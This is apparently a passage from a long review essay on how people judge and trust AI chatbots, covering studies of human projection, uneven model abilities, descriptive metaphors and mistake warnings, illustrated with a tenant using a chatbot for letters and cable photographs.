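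In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects fully never settles on dividing the work between people and the AI. If she sees the AI beat people at the hard problems, she concludes that it is more able than people and must beat them at the easy ones too. Most participants did divide the work, so they presumably projected only in part. The researchers had also colour-coded the problems and told participants that blue meant grade school and green meant high school. Without such labels, the tenant has to discover for herself that letters and photographs are different kinds of job.

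People apply human standards to an AI's mistakes as well as to the difficulty of its tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding. They showed the reasonable mistakes to about 450 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to about 450 others.

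Confidence in the chatbot, Dewey, fell 80% more among people who saw unreasonable mistakes than among those who saw reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the second. Few people went on to use it, about 6 in the first group and 15 in the second.

Dreyfuss and Raux think these parents were misled, because parents rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful. Those ratings are a good reason not to give up on Dewey after a few failures, but they do not show that the two kinds of mistake are equally informative. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may have a worse fault than one that misjudges which car-seat question it was asked. To find out, someone would have to check whether chatbots that make more of the strange mistakes are also worse overall.

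### One ability or many

Before chatbots became common, people already tended to think of an AI as generally clever or generally not. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either another person or a language model of the time. The researchers matched the two kinds of partner so that they were about equally good at each topic.

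A third of the participants never learned the real scores. On average, they expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. The others saw the real scores after every set and adjusted their estimates mostly over the first four to six sets. Even after all 16 sets, people with a strong AI partner rated it about 0.6 questions higher than others rated an equally strong human partner.

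Participants also expected an AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, but the topics were about equally related for both. When participants learned that a weak AI had done worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. After four rounds on each topic, they had learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they still underestimated the differences. The tenant made the same mistake by trusting the AI equally with letters and photographs.

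This is compatible with the finding of Vafa and colleagues that most answers don't affect what people expect on other questions, because a single answer is much weaker evidence than a score on a dozen questions. People can ignore one wrong answer and still let a run of bad scores in one subject lower their opinion of an AI in every subject.

### Predicting what an AI would choose

Many decisions that people could hand to an AI depend on taste, such as how much risk to take with savings. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) report a January 2025 experiment on whether people can predict how an AI would make such decisions. They asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions involving small sums of money, and then to predict the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user. Participants did not know that the chatbot was GPT-4o. They earned a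 bonus for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's actual choice.

He and colleagues measure the group's success with relative prediction accuracy (RPA):

RPA = 1 − |P − Y| ÷ (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

Here P is the average prediction, Y is the AI's average choice, and X is the average choice people made for themselves. RPA is 1 if the prediction matches the AI's choice, 0 if it matches people's own choice, and 0.5 if it lies halfway between.

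| Decision | People's own choice (X) | Prediction for GPT-4o (P) | GPT-4o's choice (Y) | RPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens out of 100 to give a stranger | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Tokens out of 100 to stake on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where betrayal pays each player but hurts both | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.13 |
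| Number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

In the first row, people's prediction is 17.3 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.4 from their own, so RPA is 1 − 17.3 ÷ (17.3 + 4.4), or 0.20. This was the highest RPA of the nine decisions. People expected GPT-4o to choose much as they did, but it was more generous to strangers and much less cooperative in the dilemma.

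The second row shows a weakness in the measure. People thought the AI would stake more than they themselves did, but it staked less. The formula uses only distances, so it gives 0.15 even though the prediction was in the wrong direction.

Individuals also projected their own tastes. For each extra token out of 100 that a participant gave a stranger, she predicted that GPT-4o would give about 0.35 more. More frequent AI users showed no clear sign of projecting less or predicting better. He and colleagues repeated the study with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. These participants projected their tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth.

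The researchers had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first, and newer models may choose quite differently. He and colleagues expect the finding that people project their own tastes onto an AI to outlast the other results, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI whatever it chooses. In the trivia study, by contrast, people's view of their own knowledge was less closely related to their estimates of an AI's score than to their estimates of another person's. People may expect an AI to choose as they would even though they think its knowledge differs from theirs.

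Because of such misjudgements, improving an AI can even leave its users worse off. In He and colleagues' model, the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from what the user would have wanted. Suppose a user's habitual choice gives her an average loss of 100, studying the problem would leave her worse off than that, and she thinks the AI is only half as far from her wishes as it really is. If the AI is off by 21, she thinks it is off by 10.5 and expects a loss of about 110, so she sticks to her habit. If the developer then improves the AI so that it is off by 19, she expects a loss of about 90, lets the AI decide, and actually loses 361.

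### Whether easy mistakes put people off

If people judge an AI by human difficulty, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people and real money. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

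Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. For each diagram, the researchers drew a random price, and a participant paid that price and used the tool only if she had bid at least that much. Under this rule, a participant does best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to her.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid $0.23 on average after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

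Bids also fell less than the tool's record seemed to justify. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as before, and cared only about her average winnings, would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

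The result doesn't refute Dreyfuss and Raux, for two reasons. First, a tool that failed on the five simplest diagrams also succeeded on the five most complex ones. By their account, the failures should lower people's opinion of the tool and the successes should raise it, so the two effects may have largely cancelled out. Second, a bid averaged over many diagrams measures general confidence. A participant who had learned that the tool was bad at simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on complex ones, which could have left her average unchanged.

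Easy mistakes lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them more than hard mistakes did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five easy mistakes also led to lower bids than five hard ones, although the researchers had not predicted this and found it in an exploratory analysis.

To explain their results, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well the pattern of an AI's successes and failures fits what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what that pattern is. A pocket calculator has very different abilities from a person, since it multiplies huge numbers instantly but can't read a sentence, yet people know what it can do and rely on it without worry. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because users need fewer examples to recognise a pattern they already expected. Clarity can also come from long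 experience or from the pattern being obvious.

Both patterns in the experiment were obvious, because the errors fell neatly at one end of the scale and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suspect that people would mind a hidden pattern more than a strange one. They propose testing this with errors that depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels, but no one has yet run that experiment. If they are right, the tenant could accept a chatbot that drafts legal letters but can't trace a cable, as long as she knew about that pattern.

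### How uneven models are now

*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that the pattern is still strange and only partly clear in late 2026. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of its elementary questions correctly, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4%, and the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7%.

People and models did badly on different tasks. People did worst on maths and symbol-handling tasks, with 76% correct, and best on vision tasks, with 84%. Models averaged 98% on maths and symbols and 83% on vision. The people answered a larger set of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower task types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest type for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

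With ChatGPT 3.5 and school maths, how hard people found a question did not help them predict where the AI would fail. On these tasks, it would mislead them. But the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong and where failure would look absurd, so the negative correlation partly reflects how they built the test and does not show that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. The paper also cites research showing that models complete fewer tasks as the tasks get longer, so in that respect people's sense of what is demanding is still some guide.

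A user could learn from this test that pictures generally cause more trouble than text. Failures within one kind of task are much harder to predict. The test groups its questions into families of four close variants, such as four similar pictures with objects to count. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a family, it usually did so on only one variant and got the other three right on all six tries. Someone who sees a chatbot correctly count the mugs in one picture therefore learns little about whether it will do so in the next.

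Models from different companies often failed on the same variant, though, so these slips were not random. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and people would have had little reason to suspect that it was hard for models. In Anthis and colleagues' terms, the tenant can get a fairly clear idea of which kinds of job are risky, but can't tell which photograph will cause the next mistake.

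### From one model to the next

The experiments described here suggest that people bring general beliefs to any new model. When Vafa and colleagues asked about an unnamed LLM and He and colleagues about an unnamed chatbot, participants readily predicted what each would do. None of the experiments replaced the AI partway through to see whether people would apply what they had learned to the new one.

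How far people should carry over old beliefs depends on how specific those beliefs are. The table shows how often four models in *Humanity's First Exam* were fully consistent, meaning they got all four variants of a task right on each of four tries.

| Model | Maths and symbols | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% |
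| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |

All four models are worse with pictures than with symbols. Fable 5.1 was also inconsistent on most picture tasks, but its successor was not. Someone who switched from Fable 5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra and kept the same level of distrust would reject many good answers.

A model's name can be a poor guide to how it will perform. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was fully consistent on 67.6% of task families with its reasoning effort set to the maximum, but on only 35.3% with it set to low. A user who doesn't know which setting is on might learn what the model does on one setting and then use it on the other.

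Outdated distrust is likely to last longer than outdated trust. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, refusing to use an AI is always stable, because someone who never uses it never sees evidence that she is wrong. They also show that if an AI keeps improving, people who assume it finds the same tasks hard as humans do will start using it too late, and will then use it even for tasks that people do better. A tenant who stopped sending her chatbot photographs after its mistake with the router won't notice when it gets better at reading them. She would find out if she kept sending them and could recognise a wrong answer.

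## Describing AI as magical, humanlike or a tool

The tenant had expectations of her chatbot before she used it, from an advertisement, a friend or the app's name. Once she starts using it, its tone also affects what she expects, because a chatty reply suggests a different kind of system from a curt one. Descriptions are easy to change, and researchers have tested several. The tenant needs one that helps her trust the chatbot to different degrees with letters and with photographs of cables, but most of those tested could only raise or lower people's expectations of a system as a whole.

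### Metaphors and motives

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told each of four groups that a travel-planning bot was modelled on a different character: a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". Earlier raters had judged the assistant and the executive to be competent, but not the toddler or the teenager. They had judged the assistant and the toddler to be warm. A fifth group read no description. Five customer-support workers actually typed the bot's replies, using a database of flights and hotels, without knowing what each participant had read.

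After the researchers removed people who suspected a human, 140 participants remained. They gave these average ratings on five-point scales:

| | Low-competence character | High-competence character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Khadpe and colleagues attribute the reversal to a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. But even people who read about a competent character rated the bot about 0.5 points higher afterwards than they had expected to. Those who read about a toddler or a teenager had expectations that were off by 1.6 points, but they were more satisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a description was accurate.

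In another experiment, people were more inclined to try a bot if its character seemed competent and warm. A company might therefore attract customers by overselling its product and keep them by underselling it, and neither goal gives it a reason to describe the product accurately.

People can check how well a bot finds hotels by looking at its results, but they can't check its motives this way. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) report an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about them, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to manipulate them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and half used a version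 of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people who were told the chatbot cared believed the description, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who thought it cared also rated it as more trustworthy and better at its job. Expectations moved ratings closer to what people expected here, but further from it in the travel experiment. This is probably because the conversation couldn't reveal the chatbot's motives, so people had to rely mostly on the description.

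The description also changed the conversation. People who believed the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly. The effect grew as they talked and was stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. With a current model, its strength would depend on how closely the model matches the user's tone. When a model does match it, people who test a description of the model by chatting with it will tend to find the description confirmed.

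### Magic and awe

Companies often market AI by appealing to people's sense of wonder, which researchers can measure. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel studied who is most receptive to AI, meaning most inclined to use it or have others use it. They asked people how far they agreed that AI "seems like wizardry" or would look like a magic show if they could see how it works, and measured awe with statements such as "I have goosebumps and gasp."

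Tully and colleagues found in most of their seven studies that people who know less about AI want to use it more. Between 64% and 74% of respondents in each of four polls guessed the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

The first study compared 27 countries. People in countries with more AI specialists and more AI coursework were less enthusiastic about AI products, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and life expectancy. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the people polled were mostly not the specialists. In the other six studies, each participant took a multiple-choice test of AI literacy with 17 or 25 questions.

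| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change for each extra right answer on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
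| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four general statements in favour of AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 consumers, in two groups | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

In the representative sample, people who scored one standard deviation below average on the literacy test were about 0.9 points more receptive than people who scored one standard deviation above. Literacy accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in receptivity in that sample, but only about 0.5% in the study that used general statements.

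Beliefs about what AI can do don't explain why people with lower scores are more receptive to it. In the study of 1,000 online participants, they were slightly more receptive to AI even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. They also found it more magical and felt more awe, so being impressed by a system is evidently different from expecting it to succeed. In a separate check on the 26 tasks, people at the two ends of the scale showed no significant difference in how capable they thought AI was.

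Tully and colleagues conclude that a sense of magic and awe produces the link between low AI literacy and receptivity to AI. In the representative sample, they estimated that the sense of magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10 points, which leaves most of the link unexplained. In the study with 1,000 online participants, the link was much smaller, and a path through magic and then awe was large enough to explain all of it. Both estimates come from questionnaires that people filled in at one sitting, so people who already liked AI may have described it more favorably.

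The researchers also varied the wording in one experiment, reported in an appendix. They described AI-generated music to 1,032 people as either "enchanting and magical" or "practical and efficient", and asked how likely they were to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no evidence that low scorers responded more to the magical wording than high scorers did.

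That result fits poorly with the advice Tully and colleagues give marketers in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, to stress the magic of AI to people who know little about it. The article also warns that such customers may overestimate AI, although in the studies they rated its abilities the same as or lower than people who knew more did. People may find AI magical without any advertising, and a few sentences may do little to change that.

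### When the link reverses

The kind of task mattered a great deal. In the last study, Tully and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks, each pair from one line of work. One task in each pair seemed to need human traits such as emotion or a sense of culture, and the other needed traits that people think AI shares, such as logic. One group considered tasks of the first kind, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet and counselling dying patients, while the other considered tasks of the second kind, such as fact-checking for a news outlet and reporting on medical test results.

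People with lower literacy were more receptive to AI for tasks that seemed to need human traits, but less receptive for the other tasks. The 26-task study is consistent with this pattern, since the link between literacy and receptivity was weaker for tasks that people saw as objective.

The average person's preference for AI was 1.17 points higher for the logical tasks. From the paper's figures, the gap comes to about 1.7 points among people one standard deviation above average in literacy and 0.6 points among those one standard deviation below. So the more literate group was less favourable to AI in general and also distinguished more sharply between kinds of task, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

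We don't know whether they drew the line in the right place, because nobody in these studies had to judge whether an answer was right. The literacy tests didn't measure that skill either. The longer test includes questions about which language programmers use for a robot and where data in "the cloud" is stored, but the tenant could answer both correctly and still trust her chatbot with the router.

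### Companion, tool or machine

A description can also affect what people think an AI is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The machine video explained how an LLM predicts the next word. The tool video covered which tasks LLMs are good for and how to use them. The companion video presented LLMs as social partners with intentions, and its illustrations showed the LLM as a robot, while those in the other two showed it as a labelled box. A fourth group watched no video.

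In November 2024, 470 American adults without a background in computing rated from 1 to 7 the extent to which LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups.

| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive, such as remembering or reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
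| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings even for capacities it had not mentioned. Viewers still gave low scores for emotional capacities, so the video hardly persuaded them that an LLM has an inner life. Although it led viewers to see more of a mind in LLMs, it didn't raise their trust in what LLMs write, which was lowest after the companion video (4.31) and highest after the tool video (4.77).

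Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a made-up assistant called Theta, whose answers GPT-4o had written in advance. Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

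The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but no video changed how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. However, the machine video made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 62% of the latter across all participants.

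That greater wariness could not have made anyone more accurate in this experiment, because self-contradicting answers were right as often as consistent ones. It would be more useful elsewhere, since an answer that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement. The machine video also taught people that an LLM picks each word by probability, and this lesson may have contributed more to their wariness than the word "machine" did.

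Using the assistant also reduced the effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered the survey first rated an LLM's cognitive capacities at 5.83 on average, while those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated them at 5.41. A description seems to matter most before people have any experience to compare it with.

### A conversational manner

A chatbot's manner is present in every answer. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested how it affects belief in false health information. They told 477 people they were helping to try out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got a false answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One falsehood was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

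People found the false answers more credible in the conversational style. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't pick up on emotion. A friendly style makes that assumption less likely to come to mind. The assumption has little to do with ginger or cancer, but it seems to make people more sceptical in general, and the friendly style reduced that scepticism without giving people any information about the answer.

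Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) similarly report in *The Decision to Verify* that a chatbot's warmth made people using it to search for information agree more with its wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether people checked depended largely on the individual, as some always did and others never did.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to verify it before continuing, others could choose whether to click, and the rest had no such feature. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those with a choice did so.

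Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so comparing them with the others may overstate the button's effect. The people who had to click provide a fairer test. But every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones or only makes them trust everything less.

### Whether humanlike language can help

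These experiments support the case for less humanlike language about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews that case and lists 21 concerns, from misjudging what a system can do to becoming emotionally attached to it. The paper compares the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and calls this impression linguistic pareidolia. People may still have it when they know that a chatbot is a program, just as they still see a face when they know they are looking at a cloud.

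Ordinary grammar also makes AI seem humanlike. Freire and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes the program sound like a speaker who means something. Avoiding all such verbs would make for very awkward sentences.

But humanlike language can also help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, a chess player facing a computer can anticipate its moves by assuming that it "wants" to protect its queen. She could in principle work out the next move from the code, but that would take far too long to be useful during a game. On Dennett's view, describing the program this way is justified if it leads to good predictions, and it doesn't commit her to any claim about what the program really is.

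Metaphors can be useful in the same way, because a short label can convey both what a system can do and what it can't. Khadpe and colleagues note that if a designer calls a system an administrative assistant, people will expect it to know their calendar but not an obscure recipe.

Giving an AI a human role leads people to expect the abilities of a human in that role. If the tenant thinks of her chatbot as an assistant who is trying to help, she will correctly predict that it will attempt almost anything she asks, match her tone and make sense of a badly typed question. But she will also wrongly predict that it can follow a cable, since any human assistant who can cite the repairs clause in a lease can surely do that, and that it will tell her if the photograph is unclear. The chess program doesn't cause this problem because it has only one job.

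So humanlike words are easier to justify for describing what a chatbot will attempt than for describing where it will succeed. The humanlike sentence "It will try to answer even if it can't see the cable properly" would have helped her. "It's like having a brilliant friend" would not have, because it encourages her to fill in everything else from what she knows about friends. Freire and colleagues recommend describing specific capacities that a system has demonstrated, which a sentence can do with or without a humanlike verb.

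The experiments on companions and conversational style can't establish how useful such sentences are, because they measured what people believed, trusted or accepted, not how well people could predict which tasks an AI would get right. A direct test would describe the same abilities to one group in humanlike terms and to another in mechanical terms, then compare the groups' predictions.

### Describing successes and failures together

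An honest description of a current model has to include both what deserves admiration and what looks absurd. The easy summary, that AI is powerful but makes mistakes, is true but leaves the tenant to settle on a single, middling level of trust.

To see how this hurts her results on the two tasks, suppose again that the chatbot gets 98% of letters and 60% of plugs right, and that she brings it 50 of each. She gains one point for accepting a right answer, loses three for accepting a wrong one and gets nothing for rejecting an answer. This scoring matches her 75% threshold for accepting answers.

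| What she hears | What she does | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It's amazing." | Accepts everything | 16 |
| "It's unreliable." | Rejects everything | 0 |
| "It's amazing, but it makes mistakes." | Accepts or rejects everything, depending on which half she remembers | 16 or 0 |
| "It writes good letters, but it often misreads photographs of cables." | Accepts the letters and rejects the plugs | 46 |

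The last description is not a vague average because it praises the AI for one task and warns about another. Its tone doesn't need to be neutral. The tenant can marvel at the letters as much as she likes, as long as she doesn't assume the AI is as good at other tasks. In the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues, people expected an AI's scores on different subjects to rise and fall together, so anyone describing an AI probably has to say outright that they don't.

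The evidence that such descriptions work is mostly indirect. Khadpe and colleagues varied how competent a bot sounded overall, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied its supposed motives. Chen and colleagues' tool video came closer to testing such descriptions because it told people which tasks suit an LLM. Viewers were more confident in using LLMs than people who watched no video (5.39 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale), but the video didn't change how often they accepted Theta's answers. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, most participants divided the work sensibly after seeing results for two labelled kinds of problem, which suggests that people can use a distinction between tasks once they know it. However, they learned the distinction from results, and a written description may be less convincing.

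A description that gives both a strength and a weakness also goes out of date quickly. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that "good with symbols, unreliable with pictures" fitted Claude Fable 5.1 but would not fit GPT-6.2 Astra. A description this specific therefore needs to include the model's name and the date of the test.

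## Warnings and information about risks

The description of AI that people see most often is probably a line of small print. ChatGPT's is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", and other chatbots have similar ones. The tenant sees the same warning under the letter to her landlord and under the answer that names the wrong plug.

She can learn from this line that some answers are wrong, and she can decide to check the ones that matter most to her, but she can't learn how often the chatbot is wrong, which of her two jobs is riskier, or how to check either one. The word "important" may even mislead her, because it refers to how serious a mistake would be, not how likely. A letter that cites her lease seems more important than a plug, so she would focus on checking the letter, a job the chatbot gets right 98% of the time.

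Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, in which 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% thought it never does. Respondents also marked the words they liked and disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" got about four likes for every dislike, while "but AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5. Some people wanted more information than either phrase gives, including one who asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

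Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council's research institute, advise companies to repeat vague warnings less often, explain how to check results, and mention that the models keep improving. But the survey measured what people like to read, not whether it helps them judge answers. If the tenant reads that her chatbot is "constantly improving", she will probably trust it more with both letters and plugs.

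### What a fixed warning can change

A warning that is the same under every answer gives readers no information about which answers are wrong. It can make them more skeptical of all the answers, including the right ones. It can also make them read more carefully, but that improves their judgement only if the wrong answers contain clues they can notice.

In one experiment, people became more discerning when they saw a warning. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write true answers to general questions and then falsify them slightly or heavily. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. About half of the people saw a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's at the time, beside every answer.

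| Kind of answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly falsified | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Heavily falsified | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning slightly lowered ratings of false answers and did not change ratings of true ones. Even with the warning, people recognised only 32% of the slightly falsified answers and 57% of the heavily falsified ones, and their willingness to share them barely changed. These answers also contained many clues for a careful reader, unlike an error such as a wrong title for someone's dissertation. One heavily falsified answer replaced "white" with "a brilliant shade of neon green" and claimed that space agencies were guarding a secret.

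*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of switching. Students who saw no warning already rejected about 85% of the advice, which left little room for a warning to make them more cautious. The researchers made every case fit both diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

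A warning can also lower people's accuracy when AI output contains no fabrications. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people answered questions using AI output that contained no fabrications, a few or many. Without a warning, they got 100%, 64% and 56% of the answers right. With a standard warning, they got 97%, 81% and 69%. The warning lowered accuracy by 3 points on output with no fabrications, though this may be due to chance, and raised it by 17 points on output with a few. If both differences are real and a model produced only those two kinds of output, the warning would lower accuracy overall once more than 85% of the output had no fabrications.

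### Disclaimers inside the answer

Some models have included disclaimers in their answers. A disclaimer would be useful evidence that an answer was wrong if it appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, looked for statements that the model is not a medical professional in answers to 500 medical questions. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions. Whether it included a disclaimer seems to have depended on how sensitive the subject was. A patient would have had no good reason to take a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer about drug interactions was sound.

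These disclaimers have since almost disappeared. Across all the questions, the rate fell from 26.3% for that one model in 2022 to an average of 0.97% for the models of 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested the models through their programming interfaces, so the figures exclude the warning displayed under the chat box. They also did not count advice to see a doctor. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the case. Patients could learn from it what is at stake, but they would still have to find out which answers are wrong.

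*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested disclaimers with 199 computer science students in a course at a Canadian university. The students answered a hard question about databases on their own, then revised their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check the information. The tutor handled this question badly. Revising lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

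Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = 0.06). They also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they explained more of their own thinking. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance, and Bo, Wan and Anderson later tested the idea against other interventions. The classroom result is weak evidence for this recommendation, because the difference could be due to chance and because anything that makes people ignore a tutor that mostly misleads them will help.

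The same experiment tested whether students benefit from knowing what a system is for. Before using the tutor, some read its full system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), others read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. Neither disclosure improved scores. Students who read the full prompt gained less confidence in their answers, which was appropriate because the answers were getting worse. But both disclosures raised expectations of how helpful the tutor would be, and those students' ratings then fell further after they used it. In Lee and See's terms, they had inferred the tutor's performance from its purpose.

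### Conveying a threat and conveying what to do

Research on health and safety warnings may explain why "AI can make mistakes" achieves so little. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and tests some of its ideas on AI. According to the Extended Parallel Process Model, people who receive a warning judge how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything effective about it. People who feel threatened but see no effective response tend to avoid the subject instead of dealing with the danger. The Health Belief Model makes a similar distinction. An analysis of 127 papers found that frightening messages generally work, but work better when they include information about how to respond.

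A warning about smoking hardly needs to spell out the response, which is obviously to stop. Zhou and colleagues point out that a warning about a general-purpose chatbot implies no single action. For example, a tenant should accept a chatbot's draft of a letter after a quick read, but if it tells her which cable to unplug, she should trace the cable by hand first.

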